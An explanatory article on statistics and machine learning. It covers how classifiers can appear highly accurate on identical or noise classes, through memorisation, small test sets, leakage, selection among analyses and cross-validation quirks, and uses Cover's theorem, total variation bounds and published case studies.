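# How high-dimensional noise lets classifiers reach near-perfect accuracy on data with no real class difference

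## What counts as "no real class difference", and what does accuracy measure?

A classifier is a rule that uses a sample's measurements to assign it a class label, such as "cancer" or "healthy". In machine learning, an algorithm builds the rule from samples with known labels. The usual measure of its quality is accuracy, the share of samples it labels correctly. When each sample has hundreds or thousands of measurements, accuracy can be very high even for two classes that look alike in every plot.

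A classifier can score 99% at telling apart two sets of random-noise vectors, with a thousand numbers per vector, even when the sets have the same average and nobody can sort the vectors by eye. *The infinite-dimensional nature of spectroscopy and why models succeed, fail, and mislead* (Michelucci and Venturini, 2026) reports a similar result with simulated noise. Whether the score is an error, an accident or a correct result depends on what "no difference" means and which kind of accuracy the score measures.

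### Features, samples and kinds of accuracy

A feature is one number measured for each sample, such as the light intensity at one wavelength. With p features, each sample is a point in p-dimensional space. N is the number of samples. Each class has a class distribution, which describes how often each possible point occurs among samples of that class. A data set contains only N draws from these distributions, and two sets of draws always differ somewhat, even when the distributions are identical.

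Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the samples used to fit the classifier, and it is weak evidence of anything. *Cross-validation*, a page in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, describes the extreme case in which a model only repeats the labels of its training samples, so it gets all of them right but is useless on new ones. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on samples that played no part in fitting. The simplest way to measure it is to set aside a test set. Cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce data. The analyst divides the samples into k parts, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, repeats this for every fold and averages the scores. When k equals N, the number of samples, each test covers a single sample and the procedure is called leave-one-out.

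Held-out accuracy is meaningful only if the test samples play no part in building the classifier. If an analyst keeps adjusting settings until the test score improves, information about the test set enters the model, and the score no longer reflects performance on new data, according to scikit-learn's documentation. This is one form of leakage, in which information about the test samples or their labels reaches the classifier before the test.

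Even a clean cross-validation does not quite estimate the accuracy of the classifier in hand, which is what most users want. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression it is better understood as estimating the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population. They also found that the usual error bars are too narrow. Each sample is used for both training and testing, so the folds' scores are correlated, and the standard formula ignores this. In a simulated classification problem with 90 samples, 1,000 features and a best possible accuracy of 80%, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

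Accuracy also has to be compared with chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the features. For two equally frequent classes, chance level is 50%. For unequal classes, it is the share of the larger class, since a guesser can always pick that one. *Thought-based interaction*, a 2019 paper on brain–computer interfaces, gives an example with 20 trials of one pattern and 60 of another, where chance level is 75%. With 990 samples of one class and 10 of the other, it is 99%. The "most frequent" setting of scikit-learn's *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier* provides this baseline by ignoring the features and always returning the most common label.

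*Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space*, a 2025 paper on reading choices from brain activity, also considers a guesser that draws labels at random in proportion to their frequency. If the larger class has share m, this guesser is right with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is 62.5% for the 20-against-60 split. A classifier with 70% accuracy would score higher than this guesser but lower than one that always names the larger class, which is right 75% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving each class the same weight whatever its size, so both guessers score 50%.

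### Three meanings of "no real difference"

In the strictest sense, "no real class difference" means that the two classes have identical distributions. Tossing a coin to assign each vector in a batch of noise to one of two classes produces such data. The labels are arbitrary, so there is no real difference for a classifier to find.

A looser sense covers distributions that have equal means but differ in variance, covariance (the way features vary together) or shape. The average curves of the two classes coincide, so comparing averages won't detect the difference, which need not be trivial. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations*, a 2020 paper on methods for brain imaging, considers two experimental conditions that evoke the same mean pattern of activity with different variances. The response still carries information about the condition, which the brain might use.

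In the remaining sense, the classes do differ, perhaps strongly, but only because of how people collected or processed the data. Such a difference is an artefact, unrelated to the property under study.

A dispute over blood tests for ovarian cancer shows how strong an artefact can be. A group at the US National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration released mass spectra of blood serum, which record signal intensity at each ratio of mass to charge, and reported near-perfect diagnosis from them. Other researchers suspected experimental bias, and the group published a rebuttal. *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (Baggerly, Coombes and Morris, 2007) responded to that rebuttal. In one of the data sets, the intensities at two mass-to-charge values, 2.79 and 245.2, separated cancers from controls perfectly. Both values lie in regions where this type of scan can be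 very unstable, and 2.79 is far below the mass of even a small metabolite. Eighteen values picked at random separated the two groups nearly as well.

The group had maintained that it mixed cases and controls at random, but by December 2004 it stated on its website that it had not done so for this data set. In related data from a newer instrument, the laboratory had run all the controls before all the cancers, and a machine breakdown mainly affected the later runs. Baggerly and colleagues also checked 18 values that had separated the classes in two of the data sets. For 13 of them, intensity was higher in cancers in one set and in controls in the other, which is hard to reconcile with a marker of disease. They objected that, without randomisation, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the patients or from the laboratory, though they did not claim that cancer leaves no trace in serum.

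A difference in variance can also be an artefact. If a detector was noisier on the day the laboratory measured the second class, the classes have equal means and unequal variances, but no difference of interest. Whether a difference is of interest or an artefact cannot be determined from the class distributions alone, without knowing how the data were produced.

### Total variation distance and the best possible accuracy

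One quantity fixes how well any classifier can do in each of these situations. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. Choose any event, such as "the feature lies between −1 and 1", and compare its probability in the two classes. The total variation distance, TV for short, is the largest gap that any event can produce. If the classes have probability densities f and g, it is also half the area between the two curves, as Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, note:

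TV = ½ ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx

For example, a single feature could follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero in both classes, but with standard deviation 1 in class A and 1.1 in class B. Class A has the higher density near zero, and class B has the higher density in the tails. The curves cross where x² = 2 ln(1.1) / (1 − 1/1.1²) ≈ 1.098, or x ≈ ±1.048. A sample falls between these two points with probability 0.705 if it comes from class A and 0.659 if it comes from class B. No other event gives a larger gap, so the total variation distance (TV) is about 0.046.

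The best rule for telling the classes apart assigns samples inside the same interval to A and samples outside it to B. It is right for 70.5% of the samples in A and 34.1% of those in B. When the classes are equally frequent, its accuracy is therefore 52.3%, so one feature with a 10% difference in spread is barely more useful than guessing.

Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, derives the general relation. For two equally frequent classes, the ideal rule names whichever class has the higher density at the observed point, and its probability of error is the integral of ½ min(f, g). The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half their difference, so min(f, g) = ½(f + g) − ½|f − g|. Each density integrates to one, and the error comes to ½(1 − TV). Hence:

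best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

This ceiling is also known as the Bayes accuracy. In the one-feature example it is (1 + 0.046)/2, the same 52.3%.

For classes with unequal shares w₁ and w₂, Nielsen gives the error of the ideal rule as ½ − TV(w₁f, w₂g), where TV is half the area between the scaled densities. If f and g are identical, the features carry no information, the TV term is |w₁ − w₂|/2, and the best possible accuracy equals the larger share. This is the majority-class baseline, so it is the right number to compare an accuracy with.

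A classifier built from data will usually fall short of the ideal rule. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, state the corresponding bound for any fixed classifier and equal classes. Twice its advantage over guessing cannot exceed the total variation distance:

2 × (accuracy − ½) ≤ TV

Accuracy here means accuracy on an unlimited supply of fresh samples. If a classifier truly reaches 99%, the distance between the distributions of its two classes is at least 0.98, so the classes cannot have the same distribution, however similar they look.

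Accuracy of 50% does not show that the classes are the same, because the classifier may be of the wrong kind to detect the difference. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 1.1, a rule with a single threshold at zero scores exactly 50%. Moving the threshold to 1.048 and answering B only above it raises the score to 51.2%, half the available gain. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* describes how linear decoders can likewise exceed chance on classes with equal means if their flat boundary lies to one side of the narrower class.

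When the two classes have identical distributions, every event has the same probability in both, whether it concerns one feature or a million, so TV is zero at every dimension. The identity then implies that any rule has 50% accuracy on fresh data if the classes are equally common. This holds for any learning algorithm, however flexible, and for every training set. The model in hand and the average model therefore both have 50% accuracy, so the gap that Bates and colleagues identified between them disappears.

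Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use this fact to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They label one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffle and split the pooled data, train a classifier on one part and check whether its accuracy on the other part exceeds chance. When Lu and colleagues tried the method on synthetic data, held-out accuracy was 49.9% where the test found no shift, 53.1% for a small local difference and 64.9% for a large one. Sampling error aside, the last figure implies a distance of at least about 0.30.

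Once the distributions differ, adding features cannot make the ideal rule less accurate, because it can still use the old features alone. For Gaussian classes with a common mean, Devroye and colleagues proved that TV is within constant factors of the smaller of 1 and √(λ₁² + … + λₚ²). If the features are independent, λᵢ is the relative difference in variance on feature i. When all p features share the same λ, the root is λ√p, which grows with p although no single feature becomes more informative. With enough such independent features, TV approaches one and the best possible accuracy approaches 100%. An artefact may need only a few features to have this effect, as with the two intensities in the ovarian data.

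A classifier can therefore score 99% on two equally frequent classes of apparent noise in three ways. The score may be training accuracy, which is not subject to the 50% ceiling for identical classes because the classifier can memorise its training data. It may be held-out accuracy from a faulty or small test, where leakage or luck raised the score above the classifier's true accuracy. Or the score may be sound because the distributions do differ, by an amount that may be negligible in any one feature but adds up over all of them.

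## Why can a classifier fit random labels perfectly?

A classifier with enough adjustable coefficients can fit any labels on its training samples, even labels assigned by coin toss. For classifiers with a flat boundary, a counting theorem gives the exact probability that a perfect fit to random labels exists. This probability depends only on the number of samples, N, and the number of features, p.

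### How many labellings can a flat boundary separate?

A flat boundary is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more. Labelled points are linearly separable if some flat boundary has the two classes entirely on opposite sides. N points can be given two labels in 2^N ways, and the theorem gives the number of these labellings that are linearly separable.

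The theorem is named after Thomas Cover, who applied it to pattern recognition in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965), but the count is older. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit it to Schläfli in the 19th century, and the two- and three-dimensional cases to Steiner in 1826.

The points have to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a plane falling on one line. Noise from a continuous distribution satisfies this condition with probability one, but real data can violate it. If a thousand features are all weighted sums of the same ten measurements, the points lie in only ten dimensions, and p is effectively 10. Adding a little independent noise to every feature restores general position.

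The proof is easiest for boundaries that pass through the origin. To cover boundaries with an offset, we can give every sample an extra feature that always equals 1. The coefficient of this feature acts as the offset, so a hyperplane with an offset in p dimensions becomes a hyperplane through the origin in d = p + 1 dimensions. General position now means that any d or fewer points are linearly independent.

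Let L(N, d) be the number of separable labellings of N points in d dimensions. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first N points and add another point. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so both of its possible labels work. If none does, only one label works. Every old labelling therefore yields one new labelling, and those with a separating hyperplane through the new point yield a second. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so there are L(N, d − 1) labellings of this kind. This gives the recursion

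L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1)

A single point has two labellings, both separable, so L(1, d) = 2. The recursion has the same form as the rule for Pascal's triangle, and its solution is a sum of binomial coefficients. Writing C(N − 1, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1:

L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

The count is easy to check for four points in a plane. Here N = 4 and d = 3, so a line can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. Which two fail depends on how the points are arranged. If they are the corners of a square, the labellings that fail put opposite corners in the same class and adjacent corners in different classes. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the labellings that fail put the inner point in one class and the outer three in the other.

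If a coin toss decides every label, all 2^N labellings are equally likely. Dividing the count by 2^N and setting d = p + 1 gives the probability that the random labels are linearly separable:

P(separable) = [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, p)] / 2^(N − 1)

This is also the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin show at most p heads. With 100 samples and 30 features, it is the probability of at most 30 heads in 99 tosses, which is about 0.00006. With 49 features it is exactly 0.5, since at most 49 heads and at least 50 heads are equally likely. It rises to about 0.99 with 60 features and is exactly 1 with 99, where a hyperplane can separate every possible labelling.

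The probability of perfect separation is one half when N = 2(p + 1), which is two samples per adjustable coefficient, including the offset. Cover (1964) called this number the separating capacity in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. If randomly labelled samples arrive one by one, a hyperplane can separate an average of 2(p + 1) before one makes separation impossible. The transition becomes narrower relative to the number of samples as the data set grows. For 100 samples, the probability rises from 21% at 45 features to 89% at 55. For 10,000 samples, it rises from nearly 0% to nearly 100% between about 4,900 and 5,100 features.

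Curved boundaries reach the threshold with far fewer features. Cover showed that the same count applies to any family of surfaces whose equation is linear in its coefficients, with d as the number of coefficients. A general quadratic surface in p features has (p + 1)(p + 2)/2 coefficients. With 13 features, d is 105, so a quadratic boundary can separate any labelling of 100 samples in general position.

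### What does an ordinary method score on pure noise?

A classifier may fail to find a separating hyperplane even when one exists. The perceptron, a learning algorithm that corrects its boundary after each mistake, always finds one in a finite number of steps if one exists. Many widely used methods don't guarantee this. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) models the two classes as Gaussians with the same covariance and draws the flat boundary that follows from this model. When the classes are of equal size, least-squares regression on labels coded as +1 and −1 gives the same boundary, which makes LDA's training accuracy on noise easy to derive.

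Let y be the list of N labels. Least squares turns it into a list of fitted values, ŷ = Hy, and assigns each sample to a class by the sign of its fitted value. The N × N matrix H depends only on the features. It is a projection matrix, so it is symmetric and H² = H. Each diagonal entry is the weight of a sample's own label in its fitted value. These entries add up to the number of fitted coefficients, which is p ignoring the offset, so their average is g = p/N. For Gaussian noise with large N and p, each entry is close to this average.

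The fitted value of sample i therefore has two parts:

ŷᵢ ≈ g yᵢ + (a weighted sum of the other samples' labels)

The first part always points towards the correct answer. The second is random, with mean zero, because the other labels are independent coin tosses. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights. Since H² = H, the squares of all the entries in a row add up to the diagonal entry, so without the diagonal they add up to g − g². When many labels contribute, the sum is approximately Gaussian. LDA classifies the sample correctly if a Gaussian variable with mean g and standard deviation √(g(1 − g)) is positive, so

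training accuracy ≈ Φ(√(g / (1 − g)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The table applies both formulas to 100 samples of noise with random labels.

| Features p | Probability that a separating hyperplane exists | Training accuracy of LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 63% |
| 30 | 0.00006 | 74% |
| 49 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 60 | 0.99 | 89% |
| 80 | above 0.999999 | 98% |
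| 99 | 1 | 100% |

LDA's training accuracy on noise passes 80% well before perfect separation becomes likely. Even when half of all random labellings are separable, LDA misclassifies an average of 16 training samples in 100, because it minimises squared error rather than the number of mistakes. It needs about 84 features to reach 99% training accuracy. Its accuracy on fresh samples is 50% in every row of the table.

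The formula is an approximation for large N and p, but approximations that assume the two grow in proportion tend to work well at modest sizes. *Moments and Root-Mean-Square Error of the Bayesian MMSE Estimator of Classification Error* (2013) cites earlier work in which such approximations described LDA's expected error very well even with fewer than three samples per feature.

If p stays fixed while N grows, g goes to zero and training accuracy on noise falls to 50%, the true accuracy. More generally, according to *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation* (2021), the training error converges to the true error for any classification rule of finite VC dimension, a measure of how many points a rule can label in every possible way. This convergence happens as the number of samples goes to infinity, so it doesn't help an analyst with 50 samples and 50,000 genes.

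Some researchers demonstrated an algorithm by its performance on the data used to design it. Sammon, Foley and Proctor (1970), in *Considerations of dimensionality versus sample size*, advised them that more than three samples per feature was generally tolerable and more than ten generally adequate. Foley (1972), in *Considerations of sample and feature size*, then derived the training error for two Gaussian classes as a function of the number of features and the number of samples per class. He found that with fewer than three samples per class for each feature, training error was an extremely biased estimate of both the test error and the lowest possible error.

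Foley's criterion of three samples per class for each feature became a rule of thumb, but it reduces the bias without removing it. With two classes, the criterion corresponds to N = 6p, or g = 1/6, where the formula above still gives LDA a training accuracy of 67% on pure noise. With ten samples per class for each feature, the accuracy is 59%. An analyst whose data met the criterion would still be wrong to take 67% as evidence of a weak but real difference.

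### What happens when features outnumber samples?

Once p reaches N − 1, a linear classifier can separate the two classes and also give every training sample in a class exactly the same score. To do so, it needs coefficients w and an offset b such that w·x + b equals, for example, +1 for every sample x in class A and −1 for every sample in class B. This is a system of N linear equations in p + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position, it has a solution whenever p + 1 ≥ N, whatever the labels.

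Projecting the training data onto the direction w collapses each class to a single point. Statisticians call this data piling. Kim, Ahn and Jung (2022), in *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models*, say it occurs for any data with more features than samples. Of the directions that do this, the one that leaves the largest gap between the two points is called the maximal data piling direction. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) notes that when features are few, the formula for this direction matches the one for Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction LDA uses. In that case the classes do not pile up completely.

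A plot of piled data can be misleading. If 100 samples of 1,000 independent Gaussian features with standard deviation 1 are randomly labelled, 50 in each class, the shortest w that solves the equations has a squared length of about N/(p − N). The gap between the piles, 2/‖w‖, is therefore about 2√((p − N)/N) = 6. Each class appears as a single point, and the two points are six standard deviations apart. Fresh samples from both classes, projected onto the same direction, form one bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred midway between the piles. Fresh samples generally do not pile, as Kim and colleagues point out, though they can in the limit of many features if the classes really differ.

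*So you think you can PLS-DA?* (2020) shows the same effect in partial least squares discriminant analysis, a method chemists and biologists often use to plot and classify such data. Its experiments used uniformly distributed random points with random labels, and reduced the ratio of samples to features from 2:1 to 1:200. With at least twice as many features as samples, the method readily found a hyperplane that separated the two groups perfectly.

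Because every labelling fits, a perfect fit can't be used to infer the label of a new sample. *Using the information embedded in the testing sample to break the limits*, a paper on classifying tissue from gene activity, considers adding the unlabelled test sample to each class in turn, running LDA each time, and choosing the class that gives the best separation. The paper proves that with many more genes than samples, the measure of separation equals its maximum of 1 whichever class the test sample joins, so it can't be used to choose between the classes.

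Cover's 1964 report had quantified this indeterminacy. It called a new sample ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training set classify it differently. For random separable labellings, the probability of ambiguity is L(N, p)/L(N, p + 1), which equals 1 when N is at most p. With 100 samples, it is 84% at 49 features and 11% at 10. Even when the training set determines the answer for a new sample, that answer is right only half the time if the labels are assigned by fair coin tosses.

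### Do neural networks memorise random labels too?

Neural networks have flexible boundaries and often many more coefficients than training samples, so we might expect them to fit noise too. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They replaced the training labels with random ones and left the networks and their training settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, close to the 10% expected by chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

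The networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise, and they began to fit these sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggested that random images lie further apart than natural images of the same category, which makes arbitrary labels easier to assign. A larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, even though its settings were not adjusted for the task. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2N + p parameters can fit any labelling of N samples with p features, so 230 parameters are enough for 100 samples with 30 features.

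These results challenged the usual account of why learning works. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that classical theory guarantees a small gap between training error and true error when the set of rules a method can produce is limited enough. These networks fitted random labels, so training cannot have confined them to such a limited subset of the rules they can represent. Penalties on large coefficients do not explain the good test scores either. Zhang and colleagues found that such penalties improved test accuracy modestly, but networks without them still generalised, and most networks with them still fitted random labels.

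Later researchers therefore asked which of the many perfectly fitting rules a training method selects. In linear regression with at least as many features as samples, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Many researchers regard this kind of selection as favoring simple rules, and use it to explain the good predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole set of rules. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule to good prediction in the same way, so the explanation rests on an assumption about the particular problem.

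Test error can rise as a model approaches the size at which it just fits the training data, then fall again as the model grows further. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) derives this pattern, known as double descent, for linear classifiers, so it does not require a neural network. In several of the paper's settings, test error is lowest where training error is zero.

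*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images themselves. When these networks were later trained on new images, the earlier training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### When does memorised noise do no harm?

If the classes really differ, a classifier can memorise wrong labels and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. A simple averaging rule shows how this is possible. It multiplies each training sample by its label, coded as +1 or −1, and adds up the results. To classify a sample, it multiplies each of the sample's features by the matching entry in this total, adds up the products and takes the sign of the sum.

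Suppose there are 100 training samples with 10,000 independent features, each with standard deviation 1. The mean of every feature is 0.07 in one class and −0.07 in the other, and 10 of the training labels are wrong. When the rule classifies a training sample, that sample is also part of the total and adds its own squared length, about 10,000, in favour of whatever label it carries. The other 99 samples together add about 4,000 in favour of the true class, with a random error of about 1,150. If the sample's label is wrong, the total therefore favours the wrong label by about 6,000, and the rule memorises it. A fresh sample isn't part of the total, so only the 4,000 in favour of its true class remains. This is about 3.4 times the random error, so the rule classifies more than 99.9% of fresh samples correctly.

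Ordinary training can lead to a similar rule. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for training samples that are nearly at right angles to one another, as independent noise vectors are when p is large enough relative to N. The linear classifier with the widest margin between the classes is then close to a uniform average of the training samples, and certain two-layer networks have the same kind of boundary. If the signal strength and the number of noisy directions meet further conditions, both fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict nearly as well as possible.

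A classifier can also learn signal and noise at different times. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, and it memorised the wrong labels only later. They proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two stages when separating two Gaussian clusters. Early in training, all samples influence the coefficients about equally, so the correctly labelled majority outweighs the rest. Once the classifier fits that majority, the mislabelled samples have more influence, and high-dimensional data has enough directions at right angles to the true one for the classifier to fit them too.

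Whether overfitting is harmless depends partly on the number of dimensions. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all results showing harmless overfitting in neural networks assume many more dimensions than samples. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) finds that allowing a linear classifier to have a constant offset adds requirements on the dimension, which are strictest when some labels are wrong.

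These findings changed how some specialists read Cover's theorem. A teacher writes on the pattern-recognition site 37steps that for 25 years he used the theorem to warn students against having more features than half the number of samples. He stopped because neural networks and other methods kept working well even when they broke this rule. He concluded that the mathematics was correct, but that in practical problems similar objects tend to belong to the same class, so the labels are far from random.

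The labels are random for the noise considered here, so all the means in the averaging example are zero. A training sample still contributes about 10,000 in favour of its own label, against a random error of about 1,000 from the other training samples, so training accuracy remains 100%. A fresh sample has only the random error, whose sign is equally likely to be right or wrong, consistent with the 50% ceiling for identical classes.

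## How can accuracy on held-out data look high when the two classes are identical?

If two classes are equally common and have the same distribution, every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. A held-out test only estimates this accuracy. The estimate can be much too high when the test set is small, when an analyst reports the best of many results, or when information about the test labels reaches the classifier.

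As a control, Michelucci and Venturini ran an experiment, S1, in which the two classes were identical. Each simulated spectrum had a single peak of fixed width, whose position varied at random in the same way in both classes. They scored four classifiers by five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy was 0.50 for k-nearest neighbours (which copies the majority label of the most similar training samples), 0.51 for a random forest, 0.53 for a decision tree and 0.54 for logistic regression.

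The paper attributes the deviations from 0.50 to finite-sample fluctuations. We can check this against the binomial distribution, which describes how many of n independent samples a guesser gets right. The standard error of the guesser's accuracy is 1/(2√n). The paper's text gives 1,000 spectra per class, but its table of experiments gives 500. With 500 per class, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and logistic regression scored 2.5 standard errors above 50%. A guesser does at least that well about once in 160 tries. With 1,000 per class, the gap is 3.6 standard errors, which a guesser reaches about once in 5,000 tries.

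The spread in scores between folds suggests that the smaller size, 500 spectra per class, is more likely, though five folds are too few to be sure. The standard deviation should be 3.5 points for folds of 200 spectra and 2.5 points for folds of 400. The paper reports 3, 4 and 4 points for three of the classifiers and 1 for the random forest.

The binomial formula also understates how much a cross-validated score varies, because each sample helps train the classifiers that predict the others. LDA predicts the class of a left-out sample i from the sign of the sum of Hᵢⱼyⱼ over the other samples, where H is the projection matrix from the last section. The label of sample j therefore contributes to the prediction for i with weight Hᵢⱼ, and because H is symmetric, the label of i contributes to the prediction for j with the same weight. These two contributions either both favour the correct class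 or both favour the wrong one, so the two predictions tend to be right or wrong together. On noise, when many labels contribute to each prediction, the resulting covariances add 2/π of the binomial variance, which makes the standard error √(1 + 2/π) ≈ 1.28 times the binomial one.

If logistic regression behaves similarly, its standard error with 500 spectra per class is about 2 percentage points, so 0.54 is 2 standard errors above chance. At least one of four classifiers will often do nearly that well, so chance fluctuation is a reasonable explanation for S1 at this size. That explanation is weaker if the classes really had 1,000 spectra each.

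### How high can luck take a small test?

A guesser who labels 20 samples can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. In 21,700 of them, at least 15 answers are right, so the guesser scores 75% or more about 2% of the time. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, used the same binomial distribution to calculate the accuracy above which a classifier's score is statistically significant. The table gives some of their thresholds for two classes and the chance that a guesser scores 75% or more.

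| Test samples | Threshold at the 5% level | Threshold at the 0.1% level | Chance that one guesser scores at least 75% | Chance that at least one of 100 guessers does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 85% | 2.1% | 88% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 75% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 100 | 58% | 65% | 0.00003% | 0.003% |

Combrisson and Jerbi also measured the accuracy of real classifiers on noise. They generated 100 data sets of Gaussian white noise, divided each at random into classes, and ran three common classifiers with ten-fold cross-validation on 24 to 500 samples. With fewer than 100 samples, two-class accuracy sometimes reached 70%. With four classes, where chance level is 25%, it sometimes reached 50%.

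Accuracy varied about as much with five-fold cross-validation as with ten-fold, and more with leave-one-out, particularly for LDA. Repeating the procedure 5 or 20 times with new folds made almost no difference. New folds only rearrange the same samples, so they can't remove the effect of chance in drawing those samples.

White noise is simpler than most measurements, so Combrisson and Jerbi repeated the exercise with brain recordings from four volunteers and four epilepsy patients. They used only recordings from before a stimulus appeared, when brain activity could not yet reflect it. Accuracy was again far from chance in small samples and came closer as they added trials.

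Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, estimated how far cross-validated accuracy can be from accuracy on new data when the classes do differ. He simulated two Gaussian classes that a linear classifier could separate with 75% accuracy, and compared the cross-validated score with accuracy on 10,000 new samples. Combining these simulations with results on brain images, he put the error at about ±15 points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. These ranges cover the middle 90% of results. For 100 samples, the binomial formula alone gives ±7. The 642 brain-imaging studies he surveyed had a median sample size of 89.

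Varoquaux used a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans as another example. The organisers scored every entry on two separate test sets, of 30 and 28 people. He calculated error bounds of about ±15 points from the differences between each method's two scores.

*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* reports a similar pattern for classifiers evaluated with leave-one-out tests on samples of different sizes. In samples of 20, accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. In samples of 100, it ranged from 35% to 81%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. These standard deviations are close to the 14 and 6 points that the factor of 1.28 predicts for noise.

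Luck alone rarely produces a near-perfect score when the classes are identical. Random guessing labels all of 20 samples correctly about once in a million tries. A moderately good classifier is much more likely to get a perfect score by luck. *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers* describes a classifier of protein measurements that was 100% correct in leave-one-out testing on 7 cases and 7 controls, a result that did not hold up on a separate blinded data set. If the 14 tests were independent, a classifier with a true accuracy of 81% would get all of them right about 5% of the time.

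### What does choosing the best of many analyses add?

If a researcher tries 100 analyses and reports only the best one, its accuracy can be high by chance. An analysis that guesses at random on 20 samples has a 0.0207 probability of reaching at least 75% accuracy. If 100 such analyses are independent, the probability that at least one reaches 75% is 1 − (1 − 0.0207)¹⁰⁰, or about 88%. Analyses of the same data usually make similar predictions, so 100 of them amount to fewer independent tries. The best score is still biased upwards, even if each analysis used a clean test.

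The number of features does not directly affect the chance of a lucky score on held-out data. Once a classifier is fixed, its number of correct answers on fresh samples from identical classes follows the same binomial distribution whether it uses one feature or a million. But more features give the analyst more analyses to choose from. For example, 30 features form 435 pairs, and 1,000 features form 499,500.

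A standard inequality limits what such a search can gain. If an analyst tests m rules on the same n samples of noise and keeps the best, then

expected best accuracy ≤ ½ + √(ln m / (2n))

The limit applies no matter how similar the rules are, as long as the analyst fixes them all before seeing the test labels. With 100 test samples, the limit is 69% for 1,000 rules and 76% for 499,500. For the expected best score to reach 99%, the analyst would need at least 7 × 10²⁰ rules. Choosing among analyses can therefore raise the reported accuracy from 50% to a publishable 70%, but it can't plausibly explain 99% on a test set of this size.

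Varoquaux showed how much ordinary analysis choices can change the measured accuracy. He took brain scans of a person viewing faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other session so that the scans should no longer predict them. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis, varying the type of classifier, the amount of smoothing and the number of brain locations used. With all 12 sessions, accuracy ranged from 44% to 52%. The best accuracy was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

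Sampling luck may not be the only cause. Varoquaux notes that scans from the same session are strongly correlated and that the person's attention may have drifted, so the roughly 100 scans contained less information than 100 independent scans would have. Either way, a researcher with four sessions could have reported 71% after making only conventional choices.

Journals can act as another filter because they mostly publish results that exceed chance. In the reviews Varoquaux combined, smaller studies generally reported higher accuracy than larger ones. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but he points out that larger studies may also include more varied patients and scanners, which makes classification harder.

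### Why can leave-one-out score far below 50%?

Leave-one-out cross-validation can give a classifier 0% accuracy on noise. Suppose a data set has 50 samples of class A and 50 of class B, and the classifier ignores the features and always predicts the more common class in its training data. When the analyst leaves out a sample from A, the training data has 49 samples from A and 50 from B, so the classifier predicts B. Leaving out a sample from B makes it predict A. It is wrong on all 100 samples, although its accuracy on new samples is 50%.

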